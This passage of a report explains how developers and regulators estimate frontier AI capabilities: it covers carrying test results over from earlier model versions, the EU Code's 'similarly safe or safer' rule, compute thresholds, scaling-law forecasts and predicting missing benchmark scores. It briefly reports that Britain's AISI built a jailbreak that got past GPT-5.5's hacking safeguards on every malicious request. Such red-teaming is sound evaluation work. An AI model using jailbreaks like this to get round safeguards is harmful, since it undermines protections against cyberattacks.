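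A late checkpoint is probably close to the final model, but calling it "representative" is the developer's judgement and gives no limit on how large the difference could be. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers are trying to solve this by fully testing one checkpoint, then using automated measurements to confirm that later changes stay within set limits. It calls these methods "not yet reliable" and says that developers make cautious assumptions about later changes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR and Irregular tested a "locked" checkpoint, presumably one that OpenAI had stopped changing. Testing a locked checkpoint avoids most of the problem but leaves less time for testing before release.

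Test results can also become outdated when a model changes after release. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, while the July version remained in OpenAI's programming and work products. OpenAI distinguishes the two by month, and a result from testing the July version may not hold for the one in ChatGPT.

### Smaller siblings

Developers often release a large model with smaller, cheaper ones trained at about the same time. If the large model is below a threshold and a small one scores lower on every relevant test, d is negative, so carrying the large model's result over to the small one is among the safer uses of the argument.

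The inference is weaker if the large model is above the threshold and acceptable only because of its safeguards. The small model may be less capable but easier to trick into answering. It may also be so much cheaper that an attacker can afford many more attempts, which would narrow the gap in ability. OpenAI treated its flagship Sol and the smaller, cheaper Terra and Luna as meeting its High threshold in both biology and cybersecurity, but adapted the safeguards to each model, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

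### Small gains that add up

Carrying a result over from one version to the next repeatedly can produce a false conclusion even if every comparison is accurate. If a fully tested model is 10 points below the threshold and each new version gains 3 points, the fourth new version is 2 points above it.

| New version | Gain over previous version | Gain since full test | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
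| First | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Second | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Third | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Fourth | 3 | 12 | −2 |

Suppose a model scores 10 points below a threshold, and each later version scores 3 points higher than the one before. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one concludes every time that the gain is much smaller than the 10-point margin. But earlier gains have already reduced that margin, and the fourth update, 12 points above the original model, is over the threshold.

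Measurement errors can hide the fact that a model has crossed the threshold. If each comparison understates the gain by 1 point, a measured gain of 3 points per version is actually 4, and the third version crosses the threshold. The developer's records would still show a total gain of 9 points, 1 point short of the threshold.

The remedy is to compare every new version with the last fully tested model. In the example, the developer would measure a gain of 9 points for the third version and see that almost no margin remained. A direct comparison also avoids adding up the errors of several smaller comparisons. The developer should set the trigger for a new full test well below the original margin, to leave room for error and for the next version's gain. The Frontier Model Forum says that many developers may set such triggers in advance, based on a certain performance gain or amount of time,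 regardless of how far they believe the model is from the threshold.

OpenAI's biochemistry test shows how a threshold for gains between models can miss gradual growth. The company decided in advance that it would investigate further if the score jumped 30% between models, and it compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4. OpenAI appears to mean percentage points, since it compared GPT-5.5's gain of 1.35 points with the threshold. GPT-5.5 Pro's gain of 8.29 points was also well below it, but four successive gains of that size would add up to 33 points without triggering an investigation. As a relative increase, Pro's gain was about 27%, much closer to the threshold.

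To measure how much risk a release adds to what people can already get from existing models, OpenAI is right to use the predecessor as the baseline. But this comparison cannot show that the new model is still below a fixed level of danger. OpenAI's other biology tests partly make up for this by comparing the model with expert scores of 80% or 36.4%, which do not rise with each release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, also used an older model as a baseline. It compared GPT-5.5 with a version of GPT-5 trained to answer without refusing, and found no broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security.

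On November 18, 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below its High threshold in cybersecurity, though it expected models to cross that threshold soon. It reached the same verdict on GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5, 79 days after the November verdict, was its first to treat a model as High in cybersecurity. If OpenAI had carried the November verdict over to GPT-5.3-Codex, it would have classified that model too low.

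Later results on the simulated networks show how much the choice of baseline matters. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of 15 scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex 12, GPT-5.4 11 and GPT-5.5 14. GPT-5.5 therefore passed three more scenarios than GPT-5.4, but six more than GPT-5.2-Codex, the last of these models that OpenAI rated below High.

A developer that uses a fixed baseline needs to keep the fully tested model and be able to run it again, because the test scenarios can change. OpenAI's list grew from 9 scenarios in November to 15 by April, so an old model's pass rate cannot serve as the baseline until that model has also been run on the new scenarios.

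### Carrying a "dangerous" verdict forward

In biology, OpenAI treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High because it had treated GPT-5 that way, and it did the same for later models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. This argument requires only a reasonable chance that the new model is about as capable as the old one, not a margin or an upper limit on improvement.

The tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max show why carrying over an earlier classification is useful. The model scored above the median expert on questions about virology experiments, but below the expert baselines on a test of published laboratory procedures. On the know-how test it scored 77% against a baseline of 80%, and would have passed if refusals counted as successes. It refused every prompt in another test. From these results alone, it would be hard to say whether the model had crossed the threshold. Because OpenAI kept the High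 classification, it could apply safeguards without settling that question first.

A developer that wrongly carries a "safe" verdict over to a new or modified model may release a dangerous model without protection. Wrongly carrying over a "dangerous" verdict means it spends money on unnecessary safeguards and blocks some legitimate work. This affects biologists and security researchers, and OpenAI runs a programme that gives verified security workers access to capabilities it restricts for others. But a developer can usually correct excessive caution later, whereas it cannot undo an attack or recall weights that people have already downloaded.

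One lower score is not enough to remove a precautionary classification. OpenAI kept GPT-5.4 at High in cybersecurity even though it failed a network scenario that GPT-5.3-Codex had passed. The failure could reflect chance or the loss of one particular skill, and GPT-5.5 passed the same scenario.

A precautionary classification does not show that the model has the dangerous ability, or that it is below the next level. "OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High in biology" describes a decision about safeguards, and quoting it as a test result would overstate the evidence. OpenAI's framework also has a higher level, Critical, which a developer who carries High forward still has to rule out. To rule it out for cybersecurity, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a large computing budget in new tests to attack widely used, well-defended software. The model did not produce a working exploit of critical severity in any of the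 projects tested.

The old safeguards may also be too weak for a more capable model in the same category. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 were both High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI added protections for GPT-5.5 because it was better at hacking. Britain's AISI spent six hours developing a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check whether the final setup worked because the version it received was misconfigured.

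### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice formalizes the carry-over argument by letting a company do less testing of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already accepted. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

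The text, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, first defines a "safe reference model". The company makes this judgement separately for each type of risk, and the reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
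- The company knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models. For another developer's model, the company needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

A new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three further conditions:

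- The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on quick, state-of-the-art benchmarks of both general and risk-specific abilities are all equal to or below the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
- There are no known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

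The company must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information. If the model qualifies, the company does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the company is exempt from publishing certain summaries. A talk titled *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, demonstrates that Opus is safe, and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet.

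These conditions are stricter than the general carry-over argument. The Code requires d to be close to zero, so a company cannot use up a large margin with a moderately better model, and it does not have to estimate exactly how far the reference model is from danger. The definition of a reference model also appears to prevent long chains of comparisons. On a natural reading, a new model that skipped parts of the full assessment cannot become the reference for the next one, because it has not completed that assessment.

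The carry-over argument still has weak points. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment under the Code, so the first premise may rest on little testing. Quick benchmarks can also miss an important difference. On Irregular's results alone, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have seemed no better at hacking than GPT-5. OpenAI knew about compaction, so the condition about known differences should catch such a case, but only if the company recognises that the feature matters.

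Under the Code, if a reference model turns out not to be safe enough and loses its status, the company has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped for the newer model. The newer model can therefore keep its shorter assessment for up to six months after the original justification has failed.

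## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Carrying a result over requires an earlier model that somebody tested. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, requires no test at all, and the developer knows it roughly before the model exists. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), usually with the approximation

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens of training text. A model with 25 billion parameters trained on 670 billion tokens thus takes about 10^23 operations.

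A forecaster who uses training compute to estimate what a model can do has to argue that more compute lowers the model's training loss, that a lower loss raises its test scores, and that higher scores mean it can do more. The evidence for the first step is good, but it is weaker for the later steps.

### From compute to loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the curve

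L(C) = aC^b + c.

Here b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained by the same method with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, and it reports that the prediction was highly accurate.

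Open experiments have measured this accuracy. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes Delphi, a series of language models from the Marin Project with 81 small training runs and 7 large ones held back to check forecasts. The largest used about 300 times as much compute as any of the small runs. According to *Meta Models* (2026), the Delphi team's own forecast missed the loss of the seven large runs by 0.018 on average, while a standard formula fitted to the small runs missed by 0.149, so the choice of curve matters a good deal. Researchers found similar regularity in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), where a power law fitted to 221 smaller language models predicted the loss of 24 larger ones with an error of about 2%. In *Predict before you train* (2026), forecasts for particle-physics models were within 1% at up to 113 times the fitted compute.

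A small percentage error in loss can be a larger percentage error in the part of the loss that compute can reduce. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 is irreducible. A 2% error is then 0.04, or 13% of the reducible 0.3. If the scaling exponent b is −0.15, changing the loss by that much takes 2.3 times the compute.

These forecasts also work best for models trained with the same recipe. According to *Skaling* (2026), developers usually keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed as they scale up, and project the loss for larger models at that ratio. An outsider who knows only the total compute, and not the ratio, data or training method, has much less information than the developer.

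### GPT-4 and the dispute over sudden abilities

OpenAI also tried to predict test scores. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on it from models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. It used the relationship

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k),

with α and k both positive. The formula cannot handle a pass rate of zero, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training finished. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where the match was close. OpenAI says the other groups did almost as well, except that GPT-4 fell short of the prediction on the easiest problems. This was a real forecast, made in advance, but it covered only problems that much smaller models could sometimes solve. A dangerous new ability is more likely to be among the problems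 that OpenAI had to leave out.

An outside forecaster was less accurate in predicting GPT-4's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions* reports a forecast of 79.4%, based on the loss the forecaster expected GPT-4 to reach. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, making about a third fewer mistakes than predicted.

By then researchers were already arguing about whether such forecasts were possible. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had described "emergent" abilities, where small models score no better than chance on a task and larger ones suddenly do well. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from the way the test is scored. For example, if all ten steps of an answer must be right and a model gets each step right with probability p, its score is p^10, which stays near zero until p is high and then rises steeply.

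| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

On multi-step tasks, the skill at each step improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a different problem with multiple-choice tests to the probability that a model assigns to wrong answers. A larger model may assign the right answer a higher probability than a smaller model does and still choose a wrong answer, because it assigns that answer a higher probability too.

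On some tasks, the jump in performance remains under other ways of scoring, and on others the trend reverses. The trend reversed on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. OpenAI's earlier models did worse on this task as they grew, but GPT-4 did far better, so a trend line through the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

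It makes little difference who is right to a forecaster who has only pass-or-fail scores, because the small models score zero either way. The scoring explanation helps only if someone has measured the gradual improvement that those scores don't show.

### How often test scores follow a curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Scores followed a simple curve as loss fell on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to extrapolate, or showed no trend.

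The 39% covers only tasks on which performance improves regularly, so it excludes tasks with a sudden jump, even though larger models clearly do better on them. The figure also comes from one collection of models and tests, and Lourie and colleagues found that results can change with the setting. When they compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, three behaved differently in the two sets of results. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, gave a clean curve in one and a rise and fall in the other. Even the text used to measure loss could change the conclusion. On a test of answering questions in conversation, one training dataset looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

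Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They work at Apple, where they trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and skipped loss altogether, predicting accuracy Q directly from compute:

−log Q = A / C^α.

The curve predicted scores on 12 benchmarks with an average error of 2 percentage points, for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any model used to fit it. Krajewski and colleagues argue that predicting loss first, and then scores from the loss, is worse because the errors of the two steps compound.

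The two results are easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues held the training recipe and the token-to-parameter ratio fixed, left out scores within 5 points of random guessing, and predicted less than one order of magnitude ahead. A developer planning its next model can often meet these conditions, but a regulator comparing models from different companies can't. Even then, the largest of the 12 errors was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

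### Forecasts from small models

The scores that Krajewski and colleagues left out are often the ones a safety team needs, because a team wants to know about an ability before any model has it. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get information from models that score near zero. They give the model part of the solution, or let a stronger model that has seen the solution influence each word it writes. With more help, even weak models begin to succeed, and accuracy rises smoothly. In its simplest form their curve is

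accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃))),

where H is the amount of help. They fit it to small models at every level of help and then set H to zero to predict how a large model will do alone.

The largest Delphi model, trained with 10^23 operations, solves 25.9% of GSM8K problems. The new method predicted this score to within 3 points using only models trained with at most a thousandth of that compute. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models with a tenth of the compute only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the new method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

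The method depends on careful preparation. When van Adrichem and colleagues used only one training run at each size instead of averaging several, the mean error on the Delphi models rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Delphi was also the only model family in the study designed for such comparisons. The method also needs verified worked solutions, which would be dangerous to write down for a task such as building a weapon. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try the method on safety tests.

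Another approach is to measure how well a model predicts an expert's reasoning. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks. Loss on ordinary web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the models' true order, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. A combination of statistics, such as how often the expert's next word was among the model's top five guesses, reached 0.81 on benchmarks not used to choose the combination. So even if a developer disclosed a reasoning model's loss, the figure would help little in judging whether that model is better than others.

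Patel and colleagues also used early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B to predict its final scores on ten easier tests, after about 18 times as much training. The typical error was 5.5 points when predicting from compute alone, 5.9 from loss and 2.4 from their own measure. Errors varied widely between tests, and the forecast from compute was almost exact on one and 13 points off on another. Their evidence comes from a single model and does not include work by agents.

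Small models are more dependable for choosing between training datasets. Patel and colleagues ranked 25 datasets using tiny models with about 1/100,000 of the target model's compute, and put more than 85% of the pairs in the right order. But in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025), the smallest models' results were noisier than those of larger models and occasionally pointed in the wrong direction.

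Forecasts of capability based on loss are more accurate when the loss is measured on the task itself. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted a separate curve to the loss on the answers for each of 17 tasks. The curves predicted a combined score of 0.384 for a model left out of the fit, and the model's actual score was 0.387.

Almost all of this evidence concerns questions with a known answer. Inferring practical ability from scores on such questions is the weakest step in estimating capability from compute, and knowing the compute does not strengthen it. For example, OpenAI's agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to serve models, and a single compute figure cannot account for both results.

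### Effective compute

The same amount of compute also produces more ability as methods improve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used results from about 7,000 model versions to estimate a limit at each level of compute, meaning the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. With 10^24 operations, the limit was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems. On four of six benchmarks, limits estimated from older models also fitted newer ones, with the share of models above the limit less than 2 percentage points from the expected share. In mathematics, however, the limit kept rising as newer models appeared.

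Effective compute is an attempt to correct for this. It multiplies training compute by the efficiency that developers have gained since a reference year. If methods improve g-fold each year, then after t years

effective compute = C × g^t.

If training methods have become three times as efficient each year since 2024, a run of 10^25 operations in 2026 should perform like a run of 9 × 10^25 operations that used 2024 methods. The larger figure is the run's effective compute. Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain applies the same idea to improvements made after training. Some developers have used effective compute in their policies to decide when to test models again.

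The difficulty is choosing g. Estimates range from about 3-fold a year, through about 6-fold, to between 16- and 60-fold.

| Yearly gain | Effective compute of a 10^25 run in 2026, by 2024 methods | Compute needed in 2026 to match a 10^25 run of 2024 | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 15 months |
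| 16-fold | 2.6 × 10^27 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10^28 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7 months |

After only two years, the highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of 400.

Part of the disagreement is probably about what to count. Estimates of how soon a small new model matches a large old one include gains from better data and from copying the outputs of larger models, which comparisons of training methods on the same data exclude. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which developed the method behind the ECI, reports estimates from test scores that are higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them.

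The rate of algorithmic progress may also vary with model size. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), 88% of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, came from switching from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer and from better balancing model size and training data. Both changes help large models more than small ones. Some of what looks like steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from larger training budgets, and a rate estimated from frontier models would overstate the gain for a small model.

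The Delphi models provide a rough check on the highest rate. If 2.8 × 10^21 operations could now achieve what took 10^25 in 2024, a Delphi model trained with that much compute should be strong. But every Delphi model trained with less than 10^22 operations solves 2% of GSM8K or less, whereas GPT-4 scored 92% in 2023. The comparison favors GPT-4, which was trained on practice problems from the benchmark, while the Delphi models had no further training after the initial stage. Still, the gap is so large that a 60-fold rate can hardly apply to training in general, though it might apply to models that learn from larger ones.

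### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have used training compute without any such correction. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and imposes extra duties on its developer. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, used a threshold of 10^26. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes such thresholds as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

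The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can work out its planned compute before training starts, so the threshold can require a risk assessment while there is still time to change course. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes this point and adds that few companies can afford training runs large enough to reach the threshold, so the rule does not affect most of the industry. Compute is also more objective than a judgement about danger. Two experts may disagree on whether a model gives significant help to a would-be attacker, but they should get roughly the same answer when they estimate its training compute by multiplying parameters by tokens.

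Training compute is harder to verify than to calculate. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date in two ways. As methods improve, developers can match the abilities of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using less compute, so capable models fall below the threshold. At 3-fold progress a year, a developer in 2026 could match a 2024 model at the threshold with about a ninth of the compute. The largest training runs also keep growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses an estimate of 4.1-fold a year for notable models, and Epoch AI gives 5-fold for the largest. At those rates, the largest run would use 17 to 25 times as much compute after two years, so a threshold that once covered only frontier models would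 come to include models well behind the frontier.

The European Commission can change the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). But no one has established how much training compute makes a model dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would ban training above a stated amount of compute, and their limits range from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold difference.

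### GPT-5 and other failures of the proxy

GPT-5 is the clearest counterexample, because ranking it against GPT-4.5 by training compute would very likely put the two in the wrong order. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less than GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the scale that Ho and colleagues calculated from benchmarks, while GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. The best models were gaining about 0.55 a year on that scale, so GPT-5 was a full year's progress ahead.

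Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI spending more on post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on text. The techniques behind reasoning models let a developer cut the initial stage by roughly a factor of 10 for the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on initial training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million on initial training and the same amount on post-training. Epoch AI warns that the factor is a rough estimate from limited data. The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 also counts only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on experiments was rising quickly, and with those included, GPT-5 probably took more compute.

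The count also omits computing power used after training. In AISI's hacking tests, models could complete much longer tasks when given larger token budgets, without any further training. *Beyond Training* notes that every threshold it examined ignores this kind of computing.

Developers can also train small models on text written by large ones. If the small model takes 10^23 operations to train and the large one took 10^26, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the large model's operations. The two answers differ by a factor of about 1,000 and fall on opposite sides of the EU's threshold. This kind of training is one reason a low count is poor evidence of low ability. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects that any ability at the frontier will probably be widely available in less than a year, including in open models that run on a personal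 computer.

### A filter for choosing which models to test

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these objections. They would use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, then rely on tests to judge whether a model is dangerous. *Beyond Training*, which is otherwise critical of thresholds, agrees that they are useful for identifying potentially capable models at the training stage.

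This is a good answer for models above the threshold, because if a large model turns out to be harmless, its developer has only done some unnecessary testing and paperwork. But if the filter misses a dangerous model below the threshold, nobody has a duty to test it. The answer therefore supports a low threshold that regulators lower further as methods improve, along with another way to catch small models taught by large ones. It doesn't support using a count below 10^25 to rule out dangerous capabilities.

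Outsiders often cannot apply the filter. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute in 2023, citing competition and safety, and the closed models of 2026 lack public estimates. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, but without a figure for its training compute, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the prediction was right.

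## Predicting missing test scores from known ones

Developers that withhold a model's training compute still publish its test scores, often for 40 or more benchmarks at once. But no model has scores on every benchmark, and an evaluator may want one that nobody has measured. The evaluator can then try to predict it from the model's other scores and the results of older models.

Missing test scores can be predicted from known ones because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Many tests require the same skills, such as following instructions and reasoning in several steps, and training a bigger model on better data tends to improve most of these skills together. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models on 12 benchmarks, in which a single factor explained 85% of the variation in scores.

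### A small example in log-odds

Percentages bunch up near 0 and 100, which makes them awkward for this kind of prediction. Forecasters therefore often convert a score of s% to log-odds, ln(s / (100 − s)), which have no upper or lower limit. Suppose three older models have taken tests X and Y, and a new model has taken only X.

| Model | Score on X | Log-odds on X | Score on Y | Log-odds on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
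| Older model A | 50% | 0 | 27% | −1 |
| Older model B | 73% | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| Older model C | 88% | 2 | 73% | 1 |
| New model | 95% | 2.94 | 87% (predicted) | 1.94 |

The older models score 23, 23 and 15 percentage points lower on Y, but the gap in log-odds is always 1. The new model should therefore have log-odds of 2.94 − 1 = 1.94 on Y, which is a score of about 87%.

The prediction is sensitive to small errors near the top of the scale. If the new model's true score on X were 93%, its predicted score on Y would be 83%, and if it were 97%, the prediction would be 92%. Repeated runs of the same test can differ by 1 to 3 points, so chance alone could cause an error of this size in the score on X.

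One number per model is enough to reproduce this table, once we know how hard each test is. The rank of a table is the number of such factors it takes. In a table of rank 2, the score of model m on test b, after conversion and rescaling, is

x(m,b) = u₁(m) v₁(b) + u₂(m) v₂(b).

The two u's describe the model and the two v's describe the test. If the v's for every test are already known from older models' scores, two of a new model's scores are in principle enough to work out its u's and predict the rest of its scores. Real scores are noisy, so in practice it takes more than two.

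### How BenchPress fills in a table

Zeng and Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research built a predictor called BenchPress on this idea. They collected the scores in developers' announcements and reports for a few recent models, added every rival model mentioned there, and repeated this until they found no new models. They filled some of the gaps from public leaderboards. After dropping models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight models, they had a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 scores filling 23.3% of the cells.

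To find the rank, they hid some of the known scores and predicted them using different numbers of factors. Two factors gave the smallest error. With scores converted to log-odds, two factors also gave the smallest error when they set aside the 17 newest models and predicted a third of each one's scores from the other two-thirds and the scores of older models.

They also looked at the largest blocks of the table with no missing scores, where two factors always explained more than 90% of the variation. The blocks are small, which weakens this check. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so two factors would explain a good part of the variation even if the scores were random.

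The first factor is general ability. Scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it, and it ranks models much as their average scores do (a rank correlation of 0.89). The second factor separates long-context and coding tests from competition mathematics and web search. Using two factors gives the best predictions with the data available, but this does not mean that models have only two abilities. Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept that a third factor may emerge as the table grows.

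BenchPress works in four steps:

1. It converts percentage scores to log-odds and leaves other scores, such as ratings, as they are.
2. It rescales each benchmark's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. It fits a formula to the known cells and uses it to predict the empty ones.
4. It reverses the first two steps to give ordinary scores.

The formula in the third step is

x(m,b) = M + (M_m − M) + (M_b − M) + u₁(m) v₁(b) + u₂(m) v₂(b),

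where M is the average of all known cells, M_m the average for the model and M_b the average for the benchmark. The u's and v's then correct for what the averages miss, so each model has three numbers in all. BenchPress chooses them to minimise the squared errors on the known cells plus a penalty on large values, which keeps the corrections small where there is little data. It solves for the models' numbers while holding the benchmarks' fixed, then the other way round, and repeats until the values settle.

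When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid about half of each model's scores, the predictions had a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points for guessing each benchmark's average. On an August 2026 update with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress's median error was 4.4 points. If two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the completed table had them in the right order 92.1% of the time.

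OpenAI's GPT-5.5 predicted missing scores about as well as BenchPress when it was given the scores of five similar models without any names. Its median error was 4.7 points, which fell to 3.5 when the names were included. That may be because its training data covered the models' reputations or because it had memorised some of the published scores, which would not help with a score that nobody has published.

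### Newly released models

The 4.6-point figure comes from a table that already contained the models whose scores were being predicted, and often their successors. But someone evaluating a new release can compare it only with older models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos recreated this situation for 27 models released in 2025, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. For each model, they used only models released earlier, revealed a few of its scores chosen at random, and predicted the rest.

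| Scores revealed | Median error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 points |
| 5 | 4.83 points |
| 10 | 2.57 points |

The last figure makes the predictions look more accurate than they are, because the calculation counts every revealed score as a prediction with no error. Grok 3 Beta had 21 published scores. With ten revealed, ten of the errors are zero, so the median is the smallest of the 11 real prediction errors. The distortion is smaller for models with more published scores.

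| Model | Published scores | Reported error with ten revealed | Place among the real prediction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 0.5 points | Smallest of 11 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 0.7 points | Second smallest of 13 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 4.2 points | 24th smallest of 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 5.7 points | 30th smallest of 69 |

The right-hand column assumes that BenchPress made a prediction for every hidden score. Three of the 27 models had more than 60 published scores, and their errors with ten scores revealed were 4.2, 4.2 and 5.7 points. These errors are a better guide to how accurate predictions from ten known scores are. The counting rule has little effect when only one score is revealed, so 9.20 points is a fair figure there. Much of the improvement between one score and five is probably real.

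Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam, predict a model's other public scores with a median error of 3.93 points. This understates the error because, under the same rule, the five known scores count as perfect predictions. The five benchmarks were also chosen because they worked best on this table.

### Observational scaling laws

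BenchPress has a predecessor that also used training compute. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, drew on about 100 public models instead of training new ones. The method reduces a model's results on standard benchmarks to a few ability measures S, then predicts its score on a harder task with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βS))).

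Model families differ in how much ability they gain from the same amount of compute, but the method assumes that equally able models get the same score regardless of family. Ruan reports that scores on simpler tests precisely predicted how well models such as GPT-4 performed as agents.

On the BenchPress table, this older method did worse than BenchPress. Its median error was 5.9 points when Zeng and Papailiopoulos supplied the eight most widely reported benchmarks, and 12.2 when they filled every gap in the table first. The older method was at a disadvantage because it needs a nearly complete set of standard scores and this table is mostly empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos consider it the better tool for predicting the scores of a model stronger than any in the table. Developers face that task when they assess a new frontier model, so BenchPress's lower error is not enough to decide which method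 they should use.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a predictor

The ECI does something similar with one number per model. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind it, describe a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))),

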